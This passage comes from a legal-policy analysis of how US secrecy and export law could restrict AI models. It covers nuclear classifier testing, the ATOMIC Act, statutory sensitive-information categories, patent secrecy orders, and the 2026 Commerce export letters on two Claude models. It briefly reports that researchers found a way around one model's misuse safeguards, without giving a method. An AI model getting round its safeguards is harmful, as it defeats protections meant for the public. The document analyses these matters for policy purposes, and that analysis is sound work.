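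Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, doubts that any of this was necessary. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her objection is serious if a model mostly repeats what it has read, but weaker if it can infer things its training text did not state, and Morland's article suggests how far someone can get with public material. Anthropic's account describes the method but omits the red team's findings about Claude's nuclear knowledge, so it does not settle the matter.

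### The ATOMIC Act

Anthropic chose to take part in this testing, but a bill in Congress would require the largest developers to cooperate with a similar programme. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, on 27 July 2026. According to Jacobs' press release, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act to Strengthen AI* (2026), the Energy Department's national laboratories would test advanced models for nuclear risks and help develop ways to contain them. Developers would have to provide secure access and technical information, and the bill would protect their trade secrets. The department would report to Congress within a year and annually after that, and the programme would last seven years.

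According to Deseret News, the bill defines advanced AI as a system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Jacobs' release says the duties apply only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, but Deseret News reports that heavy use of computing power could also make a company subject to them. A Maloy aide argued that testing the biggest companies would in effect cover smaller ones, because many train their models on the big companies' outputs. This is doubtful, because a model trained that way does not inherit the original developer's filters. Zhang and Henderson were particularly concerned that smaller developers would need a clear route to government testing as their models improved.

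The bill counts "the generation of restricted data" as an AI nuclear incident, along with loss of control of nuclear weapons or material and unauthorised access by foreign adversaries. This assumes that a model can produce Restricted Data. But the sponsors' description of the bill mentions no provision that would make a model or its weights born classified, and Maloy's aide said that the bill was about research and did not put "guardrails" on AI.

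ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported that the bill had gone to the House Science, Space and Technology Committee. It appears to have stayed there. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills to Advance American Nuclear* announced the passage of six nuclear bills in November, and this bill was not among them. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

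### Whether states may regulate the same risk

If the Act already covers nuclear information from AI models, it may also limit what states can regulate. Federal law overrides conflicting state law. Courts sometimes also find that Congress has taken over a whole subject, which bars even state laws that don't conflict. Lawyers call this field preemption. Zhang and Henderson think Congress may have done this for the risks of nuclear information, partly because they find no clause in the Act that preserves state law.

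Their example is California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. They say the bill would have made developers liable if their models produced novel or non-public CBRN information that led directly to mass casualties. They consider this exactly the kind of information the Act was meant to control.

The Atomic Energy Act overlaps only partly with state AI bills such as California's SB 1047. Chemical and biological weapons fall outside Restricted Data, so the Act gives no reason to displace state rules on them. SB 1047 would also have imposed liability after a disaster, whereas the Act restricts communication whether or not anyone is hurt. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not rule out punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination. A state liability rule for AI might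 survive a preemption challenge for similar reasons.

State disclosure rules would be more vulnerable to preemption. If a state ordered developers to publish the results of testing their models on nuclear topics, or to show them to an auditor without a clearance, and the results contained Restricted Data, a developer could not obey both state and federal law. Federal law would prevail because of that conflict, even without field preemption.

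### Extending the nuclear arrangement to other capabilities

The NNSA and Anthropic made nuclear secrecy work for an AI model without, as far as is publicly known, treating the model itself as secret. Anthropic kept selling Claude, while the government kept the information it used to check Claude's answers secret and released only a list of warning signs. This was possible because one department had spent decades collecting nuclear weapons secrets and could compare a model's answers with them. No agency has a comparable collection of software flaws, many of which private researchers find. If Congress made dangerous cyber capabilities born classified, those researchers could lose access to results they now help produce and check.

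The NNSA could not simply take on the extra work either, because the U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration* limits the agency's AI research money to its nuclear security missions. Under the exceptions described in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, outside bodies may use the agency's resources for a national security AI programme if they pay the full cost and do not interfere with nuclear work, and other parts of the Energy Department may set up their own programmes.

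The arrangement also depended on good relations between one company and the government. In early 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions. Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company. It is unclear what became of the testing. Under current law Anthropic could keep offering Claude during such a dispute. If model weights could be born classified, a developer that lost access to government testers might have no lawful way to find out whether its model was secret.

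## Sensitive categories named by statute and filled in by agencies

Congress has also restricted nuclear information without classifying it. In 1980 and 1981 it amended the Atomic Energy Act to add two categories, now known as Safeguards Information and Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. For each, the statute describes the kind of information and the harm that would justify restricting it, and an agency writes the detailed rules. Congress has passed similar laws for transport security and dangerous pathogens.

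Such categories partly fill gaps in ordinary classification. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Classified and Controlled Information* explains that agencies came to put other labels on information they considered sensitive but could not classify. If a statute backs the label, the agency can refuse public requests for the information, a power the Pentagon sought in 2026, and may be able to penalise people outside the government.

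### Nuclear security plans and declassified designs

Section 147 of the Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of nuclear licensees' and applicants' detailed measures for guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and of the location of equipment vital to a plant's safety. The prohibition applies only if disclosure could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by making theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely.

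The section also requires the Commission to apply the minimum restrictions needed and, whenever it issues a rule, to tell Congress what the rule protects, why disclosure would be harmful and what alternatives there were. The Commission may not use the Act to hide the routes and quantities of shipments of nuclear waste and certain other materials. Within those limits the rules apply to any person, so someone with no tie to the nuclear industry could face a penalty for publishing a plant's security plan.

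Section 148 gives the Secretary of Energy a similar power over unclassified information about the government's nuclear defence programmes. It covers the design of nuclear facilities, the measures that protect them, and weapon designs that officials have declassified or removed from Restricted Data. The department can therefore restrict such a weapon design again without reclassifying it.

When deciding whether to restrict information, the Secretary may consider how likely the harm would be if that information had never been available. This comparison is useful for AI too, because there is little reason to withhold a test report if attackers would be about as likely to succeed without it.

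Congress once checked these powers by requiring quarterly reports under both sections, but the requirement in section 147 ended in 2000 and Congress repealed the one in section 148 in 2013. Courts can still review whether either section applies to particular information.

### How transport secrecy grew

Sensitive Security Information, the transport category, shows how a category can expand when Congress gives an agency a looser test. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014) traces it to a 1974 law passed after a series of hijackings. The Federal Aviation Administration at first used the category for information such as hijacker profiles and material on baggage screening and explosive detectors. In 1997 the agency extended it to any information that its head determined might reveal a systemic weakness in aviation.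 The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over the category after the September 2001 attacks and in 2004 added lists of critical infrastructure drawn up by state and local governments.

The current statute requires the TSA Administrator to prohibit disclosure of information from security work if he or she decides that disclosure would be "detrimental to the security of transportation", invade privacy, or reveal trade secrets. Neither the harm nor the increase in risk has to be significant, and the agency does not have to choose the minimum restriction.

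The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the system in *Transportation Security Administration* (2005). By then the regulations listed 16 categories. Information in four of them was automatically sensitive, 11 required a judgement, and the last was a catch-all that required a written decision. Information in the four automatic categories was close to born classified, except that an agency wrote the categories and could repeal them.

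GAO found that anyone at the TSA could designate information as sensitive. The agency could not tell the auditors how many employees did so or how many documents they had marked. A document could stay restricted forever unless someone outside the agency asked for it, and the TSA had never used its power to declare in writing that information no longer qualified. The TSA once marked its answers to a congressional committee as sensitive, although it had not treated the same information as sensitive a month earlier. An internal TSA board had already warned that unsure employees might restrict too much out of caution or release something dangerous.

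The Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent, accepted the recommendations but objected that GAO had judged the system by concepts meant for classified information. The objection is fair in that airlines and airports must be able to share the material without security clearances, but it does not explain why the TSA could not count its own documents. The TSA was not unusual among federal agencies. GAO surveyed 26 of them and reported in 2006 that most lacked policies for designating and releasing sensitive unclassified information.

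Congress responded in 2006 by requiring the department to release such information on request once it was more than three years old, unless the Secretary decided in writing to keep it restricted. Congress responded again in 2009 by barring officials from using the category for purposes that the executive order on classification also rules out, such as preventing embarrassment. The report on the Senate's *American Communities' Right to Public Information Act*, the bill behind the 2009 change, included an estimate that the bill would not affect the federal budget because agencies already followed the same standards.

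The problems continued anyway. In 2014 the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform found that the TSA had improperly designated some information to avoid releasing it, and had released other information against the advice of its own specialists. The committee had a stake, because a department lawyer had accused one of its subcommittee chairmen of unlawfully disclosing details of airport security breaches. But the department's Inspector General later also accused the TSA of "abusing its stewardship" of the programme, according to POGO's *TSA Found to be Abusing Pseudo-Classification System (Again)*. A later review by the Inspector General was milder. It found the TSA's policies for reviewing sensitive information adequate, though some guidance on identifying it needed updating, HSToday reported.

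The category also did little to stop government whistleblowers. A federal air marshal, MacLean, revealed that the TSA planned to save money by removing marshals from certain long-distance flights. Federal law protects employees who disclose serious dangers to public safety, unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law". According to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that this exception did not apply, although a TSA regulation specifically prohibited what MacLean did. Justia's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) explains that the Court did not count regulations as "law", and that the statute itself prohibited nothing because it only authorised the agency to make rules.

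An AI category built the same way would probably leave a government model tester free to reveal a serious danger the agency had ignored. Congress could change this by writing the prohibition into the statute, as it did for Restricted Data, but that would remove a check on the kind of misuse the auditors found at the TSA.

### Pathogens: controlling people and possession

Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, the Secretary of Health and Human Services keeps the select-agent list of pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health. When deciding what to list, the Secretary must consult scientific experts and consider how an agent affects people, how contagious it is and whether treatments or vaccines exist. The Secretary must also review the list at least every two years.

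A laboratory that wants to work with a listed agent must register and show a lawful purpose. It may give access only to staff with a legitimate need, and it must send their names to the government. The Attorney General checks the names against criminal, immigration and national security databases. Anyone refused access can ask the Secretary to reconsider and then go to court, although the Secretary and the court may both consider evidence kept secret from that person. The laboratory must also accept inspections and promptly report any theft, loss or release.

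Under the U.S. Code, knowingly possessing a listed agent without registration carries up to five years in prison. The maximum is ten years for "restricted persons", who include convicted felons, fugitives and some nationals of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism.

The law's secrecy clause bars federal agencies from releasing certain records under the Freedom of Information Act, such as which laboratories hold which agents and how they secure them. It does not require registered researchers to get permission before publishing a genome or an experiment, so it was of little use to officials who wanted journals to omit details from papers on H5N1 bird flu.

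The table compares the four categories.

| | Safeguards Information | Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information | Sensitive Security Information | Select agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Theft, diversion or sabotage | The same, or illegal production of nuclear weapons | Detriment to transport security | Severe threat to public health |
| Who writes the details | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Secretary of Energy | TSA Administrator | Secretary of Health and Human Services |
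| Whom the rules bind | Any person | Any person | People the regulations cover, such as airport and airline operators | Anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent |
| Who gets access | People who have given fingerprints for a criminal-record check | People whom the Secretary's rules authorise | Covered people with a need to know | People with a legitimate need who pass government checks |
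| Penalties | Civil and criminal | Civil, up to $100,000 per violation, and criminal | Civil only | Civil, up to $250,000 for individuals and $500,000 for others, and criminal |
| Review | Courts can review whether the category applies | Courts can review whether the category applies | Release on request after three years, unless the Secretary of Homeland Security decides otherwise | Two-yearly review of the list, and appeals against refusals |

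In a July 2010 order on the select-agent programme, reprinted in the U.S. Code, President Obama acknowledged concerns that differences between agencies' oversight and security practices could make compliance so costly and complex that laboratories would give up legitimate research. He asked the departments to pick out the most dangerous agents for specific security standards and to consider shortening the list. The order contains no estimate of the cost or of how much research laboratories had abandoned.

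A drafting error did more visible damage. The House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019) describes how Congress amended the criminal law in 2004 to refer to two numbered sections of the health department's regulations. Three months later the department reorganised the regulations and moved part of its list of toxins and agents to a different section. The criminal law therefore no longer covered some of them, including ricin, a cheap and very toxic poison made from castor beans.

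The gap became obvious after police in Georgia found a substance that tested positive for ricin in William Gibbs's car. Prosecutors charged him with possessing it without registration, but in September 2018 a judge dismissed the indictment because neither of the two sections mentioned ricin. Congress corrected the reference in July 2019, about 14 years after the list had moved. An AI law that relied on an agency's list could fail in the same way, and the agency would probably revise that list much more often.

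Congress avoided this problem for smallpox by writing the definition itself, so no agency has to put the virus on a list. The ban in the U.S. Code covers any virus that can cause human smallpox, and any derivative of the variola major virus that contains more than 85% of the gene sequence of variola major or variola minor. That threshold can stay useful for decades because smallpox is a single, well-studied virus that no longer circulates, but a threshold based on today's frontier models would probably be out of date within a year or two.

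### Which law fits model weights

Model weights are more like a pathogen than a plant's security plan, because they are dangerous only when someone runs the model, while anyone who reads the plan learns how to get past the guards. A law based on the select-agent programme could require anyone holding the weights of a listed model to register, vet the staff with access, secure the servers and report thefts. Outside researchers could still publish their findings about the model.

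Section 147 is a better guide for information about how a developer protects its weights or filters its model's answers. Reading such details is enough to help an attacker, as it is with a plant's security plan. Test results are harder to categorize, because a report that a model can break into a certain kind of system resembles the transport category's "systemic vulnerability", but the owners of those systems may need to read it.

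The comparison with pathogens has limits. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never discover the theft and report it. A developer can also turn one model into another by training it further, perhaps in a few days, while a listed pathogen usually stays recognisable for years. An agency would always be behind if it listed models by name, and would have to test each new model if it listed them by capability.

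Open-weight models are even less suited to a possession law. Adding a model to the list after thousands of people had downloaded it would immediately make them all unregistered holders. The government could hardly inspect them all, and most would probably not know that the law had changed. A possession law could therefore work reasonably well for weights that a few companies keep on their own servers, but it would have to apply before the weights are published.

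Customers who use a model over the internet never possess its weights. The select-agent law covers use as well as possession, but people who use a pathogen normally work in the laboratory that holds it. A frontier model may have millions of users, so Congress would have to decide whether to require vetting for all of them or only for those who wanted the restricted capability.

### Britain and China

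Britain's Atomic Energy Act 1946 restricted information about atomic plants by default. Section 11 made it an offence to communicate, without a minister's consent, information that a person knew to describe an atomic plant or a process used in one. The minister had to consent if satisfied that the information was not important for defence, and could exempt whole classes of cases by order. Under the American nuclear and transport categories, by contrast, information is unrestricted until the agency acts.

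China's state secrets law, revised in February 2024, leaves more to officials. It lists broad fields, including science and technology, and the state secrecy authorities work with other central bodies to decide which matters within them are secret. The revision also added "work secrets", which are matters that state bodies produce or obtain in their duties that are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if disclosed. The law leaves the rules for handling them to separate regulations.

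The threshold for work secrets is even vaguer than the TSA's, because the adverse effects need not concern security. The category applies to information that state bodies produce or obtain, so it would not automatically cover an AI company's own test results, but it could once the company gave them to a regulator.

### What an AI category would settle

A statute of this kind could omit the ownership condition that limits ordinary classification and apply directly to private developers, as the rules for laboratories that hold pathogens do. Congress could also decide how serious the harm must be, what penalties apply, and whether the agency may refuse public requests for the information. Section 147 requires significant harm and minimum restrictions, which would give a court a more specific standard to apply than the TSA's test of whether disclosure would be "detrimental".

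Congress could protect research in the statute as well. The select-agent law requires the Secretary to provide for the "appropriate availability" of agents for research and education. Outside researchers could cite a similar clause for AI if the agency refused them access, although the agency would still decide what counted as appropriate.

The agency would have to make the decisions that matter most to a developer. It would decide which capabilities were dangerous enough to restrict, how to test for them and what test result would put a model on the list. It would also decide who could be trusted with access and when an older model had become harmless enough to remove. The main reason to leave these decisions to an agency is that they are technical and need to change as models improve.

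Leaving the categories to an agency also takes time. A normal rule requires public notice and comment, and until the agency issues its rules, a developer can lawfully publish a dangerous model. Section 147 lets the Commission issue orders as well as regulations, and the TSA may issue an emergency rule without notice, though that rule lapses after 90 days unless an oversight board ratifies it. An AI agency could use a similar power to restrict a newly discovered capability while it worked on a permanent rule.

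Congress could also require the agency to count what it restricts and set an expiry date for each restriction. Congress imposed neither requirement when it created the transport category.

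## Case-by-case control: secrecy orders, export letters and an unpublished threshold

An agency usually needs months to write a rule, but officials can restrict a single invention or company much faster. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. Export law lets the Commerce Department tell one company that it needs a licence. In June 2026, the department used this power to restrict two AI models three days after their release. Earlier that month, President Trump had told agencies to set a classified threshold for models with advanced hacking abilities, although Congress had passed no law on the subject.

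### Secrecy orders on patent applications

An inventor who wants a patent must normally let the government publish how the invention works. Congress first authorised wartime exceptions in the 1910s and made the power to impose them permanent in 1951, according to *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, a guide by the law firm Sierra IP Law.

Staff at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) check each new application for subjects that might affect national security, such as nuclear technology or encryption. They send flagged applications to a defence agency, where everyone who reads one must sign a dated record. The agency, not the patent examiner, judges the danger of disclosure. If the agency's head concludes that disclosure would be detrimental to national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order.

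Unlike ordinary classification, a secrecy order does not require the government to own the invention or to have paid for it. If the government does have a stake, the standard is lower, and it is enough that disclosure "might" be detrimental, under the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*.

USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three kinds of secrecy order. The mildest lets the applicant file in certain foreign countries and is meant to prevent only disclosures that would break export law. Another applies the rules for classified material to classified data in the application. A general order covers everything else, including requests from agencies outside the Defense Department. In each case, the office can continue examining the application until it is ready for approval, but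 it will not grant or publish the patent while the order lasts.

A secrecy order lasts up to a year. The office must renew it for another year whenever the agency gives notice that the national interest still requires secrecy, with no limit on renewals. The statute, in FindLaw's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, also keeps orders in force for a year after a war ends and six months after a national emergency ends.

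Applicants can petition the USPTO to lift or loosen an order, but the office forwards the petition to the defence agency, which decides. Applicants can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce under the U.S. Code. Thousands of orders are in force, but the office expects only about five petitions a year to rescind an order and 20 to modify one or allow some disclosure. Many applicants probably work for the government or its contractors and have little reason to object. Others may see little point in petitioning when the agency that wanted the secrecy makes the decision.

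Someone who knows of an order and wilfully discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The Commissioner may also treat the invention as abandoned, which ends any claim to compensation.

Inventors can claim compensation for losses that the order caused and for any use the government made of the invention. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what its head considers just, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Losses are difficult to prove because the best evidence would come from customers and investors, whom the inventor is forbidden to tell about the invention. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), the Court of Claims accepted that lost financing and lost licensing deals could support a claim, but after a trial the inventor recovered nothing because the evidence of damage was too speculative.

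The latest official figures, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, run to the end of fiscal year 2024.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year end | New orders | Orders rescinded | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

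A "John Doe" order is a secrecy order that the government imposes on a private inventor. The Federation of American Scientists considers these orders constitutionally suspect because they restrain private speech in advance. None of the 356 new orders in 2024 was a John Doe order. The Navy requested 168 of them and the Air Force 113, so the jump that year seems to have come from inventions with some tie to the government. The video *Your patent sucks* gives unofficial 2025 figures of 6,543 secrecy orders in force and 18 new John Doe orders.

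Very few patent applications receive secrecy orders. The USPTO receives about 600,000 applications a year, and IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) put the usual number of secrecy orders at about 50. The 2024 total was higher, but still only about six in every 10,000 applications.

For AI, the Act's main weakness is that officials learn of an invention only if someone applies for a patent. A developer can keep a new training method as a trade secret, and would have no reason to send the USPTO its weights or test results. An order also does little about independent discovery, because another laboratory that found the same method and published it without knowing of the order would not commit the crime described above.

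The Act is still a useful model for a law on AI because it sets out who decides, requires the agency to reconsider every year and offers compensation. The USPTO, unlike the TSA, also keeps count of what it restricts.

### The Fable and Mythos letters

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards meant to stop customers from misusing it, and Claude Mythos 5, which it described as its strongest cybersecurity model. An earlier Mythos model had alarmed officials in April by finding thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic had withheld that model from the public and shared a preview with about 150 organisations in cyber defence.

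Researchers at Amazon found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic said the government acted after learning of their report, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would not confirm or deny this when a House committee asked him in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, S&P Global (2026) reported.

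On Friday 12 June, the department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which it uses to notify an individual company that it needs an export licence for a stated item or transaction. Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often before it issued a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

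The letter to Anthropic was far broader. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access to either model, including foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Kahn (2026), the company said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone late that evening. American customers lost access too, although the letter did not require a licence to serve them. Fable 5 had been available for three days (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*).

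Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models had them too. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe deployments, but it argued that this power should come from a statute with a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the restriction in a second letter on 26 June, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the partners were a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The restriction on Fable 5 stayed in place, so for a few days ordinary customers could not use the model with safeguards even though the approved group could use the one that was better at hacking. This makes some sense, since defenders needed the stronger model to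 find flaws before attackers did.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter to Anthropic, which said a licence was "no longer required" for either model. DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to conditions including proactively detecting and addressing security risks. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic said it had clearance to release Mythos 5 to American organisations, so access to the stronger model apparently remained narrower. Another developer could not assume that the same promises would satisfy the department, because these were one company's promises in a private letter.

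### Is access to a model an export?

Commerce relied on two provisions, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the detailed rules under that Act, lets the bureau require a particular company to get a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or use in certain countries, including China and Russia.

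The second provision fits the letter badly. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the bureau a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the letter also covered people with no obvious link to military intelligence, such as a Canadian company's bookkeeper. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. A worldwide restriction therefore probably has to rest on the ECRA provision, which Mayer Brown's description does not tie to particular countries.

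Even then, Commerce had to treat the models as controlled technology. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not specify which one. Mayer Brown describes this as the first time the department treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as the controlled technology.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to the weights of advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown says only that the administration had a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, Commerce was not applying it when Fable 5 came out.

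The department's treatment of remote access was even more novel. A Fable user sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The bureau had said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the bureau did not already have it.

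Foreign users inside the United States raise a similar problem. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But the bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone chatting with Fable 5 does not see its weights, design or code.

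Commerce could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability without seeing its weights through distillation, in which they send the model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The best counterargument is that the bureau's rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce would have to explain why distillation turns a chatbot's answers into a release of technology when reverse engineering has no such effect on object code.

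Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that an answer could itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. This would work fairly well for an answer containing working attack code, since the developer clearly releases the answer to the user. It would not easily justify Commerce's letter, which restricted entire models, including their harmless answers.

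The department's case was probably stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those who worked directly with the weights. Access to weights is likely to be a release of technology, according to the Harvard Law Review. A letter covering only weights would therefore have been easier to defend, but customers could still have exploited the flaw that Amazon's researchers had found.

Other powers also have gaps. The Treasury already uses emergency sanctions law to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but that law bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control in a temporary category of its export list, once it had identified the technical features that worried it. Every developer could then see what the department considered dangerous.

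#### Who had to agree

Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review export licence applications, but the bureau does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. Fewer departments therefore had to consider a ban on all foreign users than would normally review an application to serve one.

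This saves time in an emergency, but it also means that officials with relevant knowledge may never see the evidence. Kessler's testimony leaves it unclear how thorough the evaluation was. When members of Congress asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, and that the government independently assesses frontier models.

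#### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June. The American company, which has employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5 and said that every day without the model eroded its ability to survive. The Next Web (2026) reported that it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive and signalled that it would also seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that the company argued Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and other statutes.

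Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. One of Legion's lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The case ended without a ruling on that question or on whether access to a model is an export. Short restrictions are hard to test in court because they can end before a court rules. Commerce ended the dispute by withdrawing its letter, and nothing in the outcome prevents it from sending another.

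### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, a week before Anthropic's launch. It directs agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold concerns only hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at breaking into computers would not qualify.

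The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, makes the determination after consulting other officials. The wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model or does both. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, interprets it as giving the director the final say on which models qualify. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn what they concluded about its own model.

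The order also calls for agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model in development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and then work with officials to choose those partners. The public might have to wait longer than 30 days, because the partners would get access first. The order promises to protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property but leaves the details to the agencies.

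Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked for 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. His adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new AI models. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not use the order itself to challenge a designation or a leak of the developer's secrets.

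Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that only part of the system is voluntary. A developer may refuse to hand over its model but cannot refuse the label, which the NSA assigns using a test the developer can neither see nor contest. The label alone imposes no duties under the order, so its practical effect would depend on how others responded. Commerce, for instance, might treat it as a reason to send an export letter, and customers or insurers might react if it became public.

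The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the opposite weakness, that the government could miss a dangerous model if its developer declined to take part, the agencies defined the category too narrowly or the review was too short. Collecting sensitive details about several companies' models in federal systems would also create a tempting target for hackers and foreign spies.

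#### GPT-5.6 before the framework existed

Agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework, but before then OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. On 26 June, the day of Commerce's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch.

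OpenAI described the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the framework. The preview lasted at least 12 days. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

OpenAI agreed to the delay, and there is no public sign that the government threatened it. But it agreed two weeks after Commerce had forced Anthropic's newest models offline, and someone at OpenAI very likely thought about that.

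#### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework around the deadline. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News) reports that a White House official confirmed this to reporters and announced a meeting with industry, but gave no details of the framework's contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. The White House told Semafor that it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish it.

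*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September groups on both the left and the right were asking for the framework to be published, and that developers of open-source models had largely been absent from the preview given to industry. Companies that have read the framework can plan their releases around it, which gives them an advantage over smaller rivals that have to guess what it says. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, also wrote to the White House asking for the text.

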